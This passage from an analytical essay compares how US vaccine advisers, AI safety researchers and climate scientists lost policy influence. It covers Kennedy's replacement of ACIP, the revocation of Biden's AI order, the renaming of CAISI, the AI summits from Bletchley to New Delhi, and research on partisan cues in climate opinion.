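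A count of states is a better measure of how widespread the reaction was than of how far it went, because it gives a ban on one kind of mandate the same weight as a general limit on emergency orders. Some of the fights were also within a party. In March 2021, Ohio's Republican legislators overrode the veto of Governor DeWine, a fellow Republican, to give themselves the power to cancel health orders. They said that elected representatives should decide on measures that close businesses for months. Health officers answered that an outbreak can grow many times over before a legislature meets. Since the new limits generally apply to any disease, they would also affect the response to one much deadlier than COVID-19.

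### Kennedy takes over federal vaccine policy

The federal reversal came with Trump's second term. The Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary on February 13, 2025, by 52 to 48. Kennedy, a lawyer, had led a group that campaigns against vaccines. He had been a Democrat for most of his life and ran for president as an independent before endorsing Trump. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician, cast a crucial vote for him after saying that Kennedy had promised to keep ACIP's recommendations unchanged. In March the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH.

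On May 27 Kennedy told the CDC, without consulting ACIP, to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The agency dropped the recommendation for pregnant women and moved the children's vaccine to shared decision-making. On June 9 he removed all 17 members of ACIP, and two days later he began appointing replacements.

HHS gave two reasons for replacing the whole committee. Kennedy argued that conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that only a complete change could restore public trust. The department also said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so Trump could not otherwise have named a majority until 2028. The second reason has some force, because a president's opponents should not be able to lock in an advisory panel for most of his term. It justifies replacing members, but not abandoning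 the usual way of choosing them. According to Murphy, Kennedy skipped the rigorous screening that the department had used for decades.

The new committee took three votes in 2025 that the pediatricians later challenged:

- In June it recommended removing thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from flu vaccines.
- In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines to shared decision-making for adults and children.
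- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose that newborns had routinely received.

Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from ACIP's working groups, calling the societies special interests. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August, he warned that doctors who followed it instead of the CDC's schedule where the two differed would lose protection from lawsuits. Several groups of Democratic-led states also began issuing their own vaccine advice.

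### The dismissal of the CDC director

The CDC director could refuse to adopt the new committee's recommendations, so the choice of director mattered. In March 2025, the White House withdrew Trump's first nominee, the former congressman David Weldon, an hour before his hearing. Trump's second nominee, Susan Monarez, took office at the end of July 2025, and the administration dismissed her less than a month later.

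Officials and Monarez disagree about why she was removed. Officials said she was not aligned with the president's agenda, according to the Associated Press' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). Monarez told senators in September that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for blanket approval. Several senior CDC scientists resigned after her removal. By August 2026, the agency had lost more than 3,000 employees, over a quarter of its workforce, to layoffs and resignations.

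Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy at HHS, replaced her as acting director. In February 2026 Bhattacharya took on the job while still running the NIH. Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, then headed the two agencies whose leaders he had opposed in 2020. On August 5 the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz, a physician and former deputy surgeon general, as director by 51 votes to 44. At her hearing, senators from both parties questioned whether she would resist an order from Kennedy that went against the science. She replied that neither he nor the president would give such an order, according to *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota.

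### The childhood schedule and the court ruling of March 2026

In December 2025 Trump ordered HHS to compare the American childhood vaccine schedule with those of other rich countries. On January 5, 2026, O'Neill cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without ACIP's involvement. He limited the recommendations for vaccines against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B, COVID-19 and several other diseases to high-risk groups, shared decision-making, or both. Officials argued that countries with shorter schedules and fewer mandates keep vaccination rates high through trust, and that a shorter American list would make parents more willing to accept the vaccines on it.

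On March 16 Murphy suspended the January memo, the appointments of 13 ACIP members, and all the votes the new committee had taken. He found that the pediatricians would probably win their arguments that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without ACIP, because so many statutes refer to ACIP by name, and that Kennedy's committee violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Another Massachusetts judge had applied the same law to the Energy Department's climate group six months before. Only about six of the 15 members then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines, according to a summary of the ruling by History of Vaccines.

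The government's lawyers had argued that the schedule was a matter for HHS alone, because Congress had given it general authority to advise the states on health. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy that encouraged people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said it could not. Murphy disagreed, though he conceded that it was a close question whether the pediatricians would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. His order is preliminary, so the case has no final judgment yet.

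The ruling restored most of the old schedule but left no committee to update it. ACIP postponed the meeting planned for that week and, as of October, had not met since December 2025. William Schaffner, an infectious-disease specialist who has long advised the committee, said in ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* that insurers and federal programs may not cover newly licensed vaccines without its votes. Justice Department lawyers Woodward and Zorn complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

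The government appealed the suspension of the 13 appointments but not the loss of the new schedule or the votes. At a hearing on October 6, the government's lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while a judge might block anyone he named (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Chief Judge David Barron seemed receptive to part of the appeal, saying that Murphy had not explained what legal authority he had to block the appointees. If the government wins, Kennedy's members could return and vote on the same changes again, this time with ACIP formally involved.

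### Trump's executive orders and the WHO

Trump meanwhile tried to change vaccine policy himself. In May 2026 he issued an executive order directing the CDC to align its schedule with the January assessment. He issued a second on August 10, published in full in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). In it he named 11 diseases as the ones all children should be vaccinated against, and advised states to reconsider their school requirements. He also called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots once manufacturers offer them in the United States, and told the attorney general to support lawsuits over religious and medical exemptions.

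The order binds federal employees but not states or doctors, and it does not change the schedule. Only the CDC director can do that, after an open ACIP meeting, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026). In *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026), the law professor Dorit Reiss says Schwartz would probably face the same legal challenge as O'Neill if she tried to act on the order without the committee. The order could still affect vaccination, because state legislators who want fewer school requirements can now cite a president and parents have two conflicting federal lists.

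Trump had more freedom in dealing with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates responses to epidemics. He first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, but Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on January 20, 2025, and the United States left on January 22, 2026, after the one-year notice period that Congress set when the country joined in 1948.

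| Federal change | Position at the October 2026 hearing |
|---|---|
| May 2025 directive on COVID-19 vaccines | Outside Murphy's order; healthy children still get the vaccine by shared decision |
| Removal of ACIP's 17 members | They have not returned |
| Appointment of 13 replacements | Suspended, with an appeal pending |
| ACIP's votes in 2025 | Suspended; the government did not appeal |
| January 2026 childhood schedule | Suspended; the government did not appeal |
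| August 2026 executive order | Binding on agencies, without power to change the schedule |
| Exit from the WHO | Complete |

The schedule in force in August 2026 recommended routine vaccination against 16 diseases, by Mosbergen's count. Others count 17 or 18, depending on whether they include COVID-19 and vaccines meant only for some children.

### Confidence in scientists by party

Pew has regularly asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In January 2019, 86 percent had at least a fair amount. The table shows later results by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

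| At least a fair amount of confidence | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 91% | 85% | 6 |
| October 2023 | 73% | 86% | 61% | 25 |
| October 2024 | 76% | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| October 2025 | 77% | 90% | 65% | 25 |

Nearly all of the Republican decline came before Kennedy took office, so his policies cannot have caused it, though the decline may have made them easier to carry out. National confidence has risen four points since 2023, but the gap between the parties is as wide as it was then. Democrats are almost as confident as they were in April 2020, while Republican confidence is 20 points lower than it was that month.

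The question covers scientists of every kind, so it is an imprecise measure of trust in health officials. Its threshold, at least a fair amount of confidence, is also low enough that two thirds of Republicans still meet it. Republican support for requiring vaccination in public schools also fell, from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, while Democratic support stayed almost the same, at 85 percent. The dispute began with emergency measures against one new virus and spread to a requirement that most Republicans had long accepted.

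### Public health on the five parts of policy standing

| Part of standing | Before the pandemic | Position in late 2026 | Extent of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Independent experts and medical societies helped to shape vaccine policy | Kennedy removed the experts from ACIP and the societies from its working groups | Severe in the federal government |
| Legal mandate | Broad emergency powers in the states; ACIP's role in federal law | At least 30 states have limited those powers; ACIP's role is intact | Large in the states, small in federal law |
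| Staff and money | A stable CDC workforce | The CDC has lost more than a quarter of its staff | Large |
| Use of findings | CDC directors normally adopted ACIP's advice | Most of the old schedule survives by court order, with no working committee to revise it | Severe, though judges have limited it |
| Public trust | Small differences between the parties | A gap of 25 points in confidence in scientists | Mostly among Republicans |

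Public-health agencies kept more of their funding than of their staff, as in climate science. The administration asked for deep cuts to the CDC and the NIH for 2026, but Congress kept both budgets close to their previous levels.

Public health differed from climate science mainly in what the administration did with the experts' own institutions. The five climate dissenters worked outside the National Climate Assessment, and their report had no legal force. Kennedy kept ACIP but replaced its members, because insurers and federal programs must act on the committee's votes regardless of who its members are. His appointees changed the official vaccine schedule three times before a judge suspended their votes.

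## AI safety policy from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 New Delhi summit

### What AI safety researchers had gained by late 2023

AI safety researchers never had an institution as firmly rooted in law as ACIP. Almost all their gains in Washington came from the president and the Commerce Department, and they came quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, the leading AI companies promised the White House they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release. By early November, the United States had issued a presidential order on AI, announced plans for a testing institute and signed a joint declaration with 27 other countries,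 including China.

### Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. The strictest provisions of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

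- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception.

Security officials had worried about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks long before ChatGPT. The concern that AI could evade human control came from AI safety researchers, and many computer scientists considered it speculative.

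Companies building these models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They had to report who held a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone who has them run the model, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm, and explain what they had done about the problems found. But companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order gave officials no power to stop them.

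Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10^20 operations per second, also had to report them. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at roughly a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the duty was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

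Computing was a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It was also a crude trigger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The order therefore required the department to update the definition regularly.

The Biden administration based the order's reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. It used a separate emergency-powers law for a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for both kinds of report in 2024 but finished neither set before Biden left office. Using existing laws let Biden act without a vote in Congress,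 but it left the reporting requirement dependent on an executive order.

Safety and security came first among the order's eight guiding principles. The others were innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The civil-rights passage cited Biden's 2023 order on racial equity and called for action against discrimination by AI systems in hiring, housing and healthcare. A Republican who wanted the government to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might still have objected to much of the rest of the order. A president could revoke the whole order more easily than separate the parts he supported from those he opposed.

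### The AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements

Two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks. The department presented the companies' voluntary promises and the order's reporting requirement as parts of a single policy, with the institute supplying technical expertise.

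The institute was small, but members of both parties supported it. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed its first $10 million, which Congress included in the budget for fiscal 2024 (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped write Biden's order as a White House economic adviser (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*). Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions. In Haas's terms, Christiano was a member of the epistemic community who had moved into government, where his influence might last.

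In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding. Either company could refuse to supply a model or ignore the advice. This weakness later proved useful because the agreements did not depend on the executive order and could continue without it.

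### The Republican pledge and the revocation

Donald Trump opposed the order almost from the start. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party pledged in its platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention the reporting duty, the testing of models or the institute.

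Some critics had a narrower objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House should not have tried to make AI law by decree, according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Someone could hold that view and still want Congress to require the same reports.

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, when the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 presidential actions. Biden's AI order was 59th on the list. The list also included his main orders on climate policy and several on COVID-19, so all three expert communities lost policies in their fields to the same order. Its opening statement of purpose attacked diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

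The reporting duty ended that day, along with the instructions that agencies had not yet carried out. The institute survived because the order had not created it, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect. NIST's published guidance also stayed available to companies.

### The order of January 23 and the director's departure

Three days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto, the technology investor David Sacks, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that hindered the new policy. The three advisers also had 180 days to write an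 action plan.

The order's opening section referred to revoking harmful AI policies, but the order didn't name any to revoke, as Fortune (2025) noted. It singled out only two budget office memoranda, on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave officials 60 days to revise them. Again, the order did not mention the institute, and for several months nobody outside the government could tell whether the institute would last.

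Kelly left as the institute's director in early February, a year after her appointment. Her departure put the institute's direction in doubt, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those still on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was so new, and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, warned that the cuts might end the institute. It survived and went on testing models, and Christiano stayed. The episode is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety in particular, because the reported plan targeted recent hires across the government, whatever they worked on.

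### The renaming of June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His stated reason, quoted by CIO Dive, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This complaint fits the institute's work poorly, because the institute had issued no regulations, had no power to issue any, and tested models only with their developers' consent. It better fits the wider Biden agenda on bias and misinformation. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI experts and said he wanted light standards that the rest of the world would adopt, as in cybersecurity.

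Supporters of the office were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, who called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. Carson's group wanted the center to keep its funding, so it had a reason to stress continuity, but the center's tasks partly support both views.

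Much stayed the same. According to a NIST summary (2025), the center remained inside NIST and would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Biden had given the institute nearly the same role in an October 2024 national security memorandum. The center would still evaluate models for dangerous abilities, and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

But the list of dangers became shorter. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's definition had listed weapons and cyberattacks first, followed by models that escape human control. The new examples omitted this third danger, and the focus on "demonstrable" risks seems to disfavor it, because such a failure is hard to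 demonstrate before it happens. Staff could still study the problem, but the government no longer gave it as a reason for having the office.

The center also acquired tasks that had little to do with safety. It would compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities in models from rival countries, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current web page under its later name, still lists these duties. In March 2026 the center's chief of staff presented five focus areas: the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Testing American models for danger was not a separate focus area, though it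 could fall under secure deployment. By then Carvao's reading had become the better description of the center's priorities, though Carson's still fit its day-to-day testing.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan welcomed the revocation of Biden's order, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also recommended a good deal of research and testing that safety researchers wanted. It acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

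| Subject | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's plan of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Compulsory | None |
| Tests for weapons and cyber risks | Companies had to submit their own results | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers |
| Research on understanding and controlling models | Testing guidelines and facilities | A defense research program on interpretability, control and robustness |
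| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition of federal research funding | The same condition, with enforcement |
| Discrimination and misinformation | Agencies should prevent discrimination by AI systems | NIST should remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework |
| Foreign models | Reports on foreign customers of US cloud companies | CAISI checks Chinese models for censorship and security flaws |

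The plan's testing section pleased several groups that work on AI risk. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, singled it out for praise but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* that it was pleased the administration was taking AI security seriously. A background paper for a hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) found that many of the plan's ideas, including better methods for evaluating AI, matched recommendations in an earlier report by Republican and Democratic members.

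In 2025, while the administration was dismissing climate and vaccine advisers, its AI plan called for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. But the plan contained only recommendations and required nothing of companies. Biden's order had required developers of large enough models to share their test results with the government, whereas the plan let developers decide what to share.

The plan also put pressure on states by telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and to limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. It said the federal government would not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not define which laws those were.

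### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

After Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, states became the main source of binding rules. In September 2025 California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The law partly replaces Biden's order and uses the same threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

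Trump moved against state laws on December 11, 2025, with the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025). He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially new ones, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. His example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which he said might compel models to give false answers. He did not mention California's law or catastrophic risk. The order attacked state laws by several routes:

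- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to certain leftover broadband funds.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.
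- Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress with the same effect, while leaving alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The order did not repeal any state law, because only a court or Congress could do that, and by February 2026 neither had. California's rules had taken effect in January, and New York's governor had signed a similar law about a week after Trump's order. The order's immediate effect was to threaten states. A legislator in a poorer state now had to weigh an AI safety bill against a possible lawsuit and the loss of broadband money. Until then Trump had mostly withdrawn federal policies, but now he was trying to prevent others from replacing them.

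### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

International meetings moved away from safety over the same period, though American politics explains only part of the change. In November 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments to the first meeting, at Bletchley Park, to discuss the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them. In the resulting declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

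| Summit | Main agenda | Declaration | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China |
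| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China and India but not the US or the UK |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and growth, with safety as one of seven themes | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the US, the UK and China |

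Safety researchers' influence abroad was probably greatest at the Seoul summit. There, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. During the summit, the Department of Commerce published the US safety institute's strategy and announced a global network of safety institutes, which met in San Francisco that November.

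Before Trump returned to office, the French government had changed the next summit's title to "Action" and widened its agenda. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He criticized Europe's technology regulations and warned governments against tightening their control over AI companies, though he added that some safety concerns remained. According to press reports before the summit, the American delegation would not include the institute's staff.

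The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. In his speech, Vance objected to excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Many safety researchers also found the statement weak, so refusing to sign it did not necessarily mean rejecting their views.

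Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would no longer work on bias or misinformation. Sunak's Conservatives had founded the institute, and the Labour government that succeeded them in July 2024 was not hostile to it and kept it running. The renaming did not reduce its resources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that by mid-2026 the institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. A government can therefore stop using the word "safety" without giving up the work, so the American renaming alone is poor evidence of a partisan reversal.

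The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first held in a developing country. India's government wanted to discuss who would benefit from AI, under the headings of people, planet and progress. The United States signed the declaration this time, but its commitments were voluntary and modest. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Shortly before the summit, the United States had declined to endorse the second *International AI Safety Report*, although it had backed the first a year earlier. Governments had commissioned this review of the evidence at Bletchley, modelling it loosely on the IPCC.

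### AI safety on the five parts of policy standing

| Part of standing | Strongest position, 2023 to 2024 | Position in February 2026 | Extent of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers advised the White House, and an author of the order ran the institute | Advisers focused on growth led AI policy; technical staff still dealt with the companies | Large in the White House, small at the technical level |
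| Legal mandate | The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | No federal duty; state laws in force but under threat | Complete at the federal level |
| Staff and money | $10 million a year for the institute | The same $10 million | Small |
| Use of findings | Companies received test results and advice before release | Testing continued by agreement, with narrower aims | Partial |
| Public trust | No regular survey of trust in AI safety researchers | Still none | Unknown |

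Money is the easiest of the five to check. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress had rejected the steep cuts to science that Trump proposed for that year, according to a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee. The center kept its funding, but its budget was already small. In a letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups compared the $10 million with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for the whole agency, which means the center received about half of one percent of NIST's budget.

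The legal mandate weakened the most because no statute established the AI institute or required reports on frontier models. When Trump revoked Biden's order, safety researchers had no law on which to base a lawsuit, unlike the pediatricians who sued over ACIP.

How the findings were used is harder to judge, because the institute and the companies kept most test results private. Under Biden, as under Trump, a company could read the institute's advice and release its model unchanged. But by February 2026 the government had lost the power to demand the companies' own test results. The loss mattered most for developers without a testing agreement, which included Elon Musk's company xAI in the institute's first year.

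## The view that party leaders and affected industries turned voters against the experts

Researchers who blame party leaders and industry for the experts' loss of influence have built their case mostly on climate change, where the documents and polls go back furthest. The best-known version is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It follows a few physicists, including Frederick Seitz, who had made their names in Cold War weapons and space programs and later disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and finally global warming. Tobacco companies had discovered in the 1950s that they only had to persuade people that scientists still disagreed about whether cigarettes were harmful, since few voters will accept a costly rule against an unproven danger. Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists used this method on each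 subject in turn, mainly because they feared that environmental regulation would lead to socialism.

In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), the sociologists McCright and Dunlap write that environmentalists and climate scientists had convinced policymakers by the early 1990s that warming was a real problem. Conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians, with support from oil and coal companies, then organized to discredit the evidence because the problem seemed to call for regulation and an international treaty. The sociologist Robert Brulle calculated in 2014 that 91 organizations in this movement had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Most of them also worked on other subjects, so only part of that money went to climate work, and nobody knows how much.

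These authors describe a sequence of steps:

1. Scientists report a danger, and the obvious remedy would cost certain companies money or offend people who dislike regulation.
2. Companies and sympathetic donors pay think tanks and a few credentialed dissenters to stress what remains uncertain.
3. Journalists who want to report both sides quote the dissenters next to mainstream scientists, and party leaders cite them in speeches and hearings.
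4. Voters take these elite cues, beginning with the people who follow politics most closely.
5. Once the party's voters distrust the experts, its officeholders can ignore or dismiss them at little political cost.

### The petroleum plan and the Luntz memo

Two leaked documents support the second and third steps. In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto negotiations, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, convened a team to plan a campaign about climate science. The team's members came from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity producer Southern Company and several conservative policy groups. The team defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and journalists recognized the uncertainties in climate science, and the Kyoto treaty's promoters appeared out of touch with reality. It proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent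 in the debate, and to supply material to reporters and schools, on a budget of several million dollars. When *The New York Times* revealed the draft that month, industry representatives said they had not yet approved or funded it.

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave similar advice to his party's politicians in a memo from about 2002. He wrote that voters believed there was no scientific consensus on warming, and that they would change their views if they came to think the question was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to continue to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate." He acknowledged in the same memo that the scientific debate was closing against them. In 2019 he told a committee of Democratic senators that he had been wrong.

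Both documents show what their writers intended, but not that the campaign worked. Luntz's memo also fits the theory imperfectly, because he was describing a doubt he had already found among voters and wanted to preserve. Justin Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) comes closer to measuring an effect. Farrell analyzed about 40,000 texts from 1993 to 2013 by 164 organizations opposed to climate policy, and found that the organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written polarizing material. But companies may have chosen to fund groups that already wrote that way.

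McCright and Dunlap note that after Kyoto many fossil fuel companies, though notably not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science and began advertising their concern for the environment. Yet the gap between Democratic and Republican voters grew mostly after 2001. If industry started the campaign against the science, think tanks and politicians were able to continue it with less help from companies.

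### Education and the party gap, 2001 to 2010

To see whether the split among politicians had reached the public, McCright and Dunlap pooled ten annual Gallup polls, each with 1,000 to 1,060 respondents. They examined two questions about belief (whether warming had begun and whether humans caused it) and two about personal concern. They adjusted for age, sex, race, income, churchgoing and sympathy with the environmental movement. The parties moved apart on all four questions. People switching parties cannot explain the whole trend, because liberals and conservatives also moved apart on all four, and the gap between them on whether warming had begun grew from 18 to 44 points.

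Their more revealing result concerns people who should have known the most.

| Share saying the effects of warming have begun, 2001 to 2010 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Without a college degree | 59% | 40% |
| With a college degree | 79% | 45% |
| Say they understand the issue less than very well | 62% | 44% |
| Say they understand it very well | 79% | 37% |

Republicans who claimed to understand global warming very well were the least likely to think it had begun, and a college education made only a small difference to Republicans' views. If they had doubted warming because they had not heard the evidence, the better informed among them should have doubted it less. The theory of elite cues predicts the observed pattern, because attentive people hear more from their own side's leaders and news outlets.

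But McCright and Dunlap did not measure what any respondent had heard. Educated people may be better at defending an opinion they already hold, and a strong opinion may lead someone to report understanding the issue very well. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, came closer to testing the effect of party cues. Using Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, Guber found that voters had sorted by party only where they were familiar with the cues from party elites. The study also found similar partisan patterns on other environmental problems. A campaign against climate science can hardly have produced those patterns, so part of the climate split must come from a wider dispute over environmental regulation. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, likewise treat the climate split as part of a broader polarization.

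### Whether Republican or Democratic leaders moved Republican voters

*Shifting public opinion on climate change*, a 2012 analysis by Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, tested several possible influences on changes in American concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect, and publicizing scientific information had very little. News coverage mattered, but its volume depended largely on what politicians were doing and on the economy. The model accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, according to State of the Planet (2012), Columbia University's climate news site.

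That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model with a few dozen quarterly observations and many possible causes will often fit closely by chance. When the team extended the work to 2013, using 74 surveys, elite cues remained important but weather also had an effect, and the researchers warned that they had too few observations for firm conclusions about causes. They were also trying to explain the national level of concern, not the gap between the parties. In a separate analysis by party, scientific reports raised concern among Democrats and had no effect on Republicans' concern, while some messages from liberal media seemed to make Republicans less concerned.

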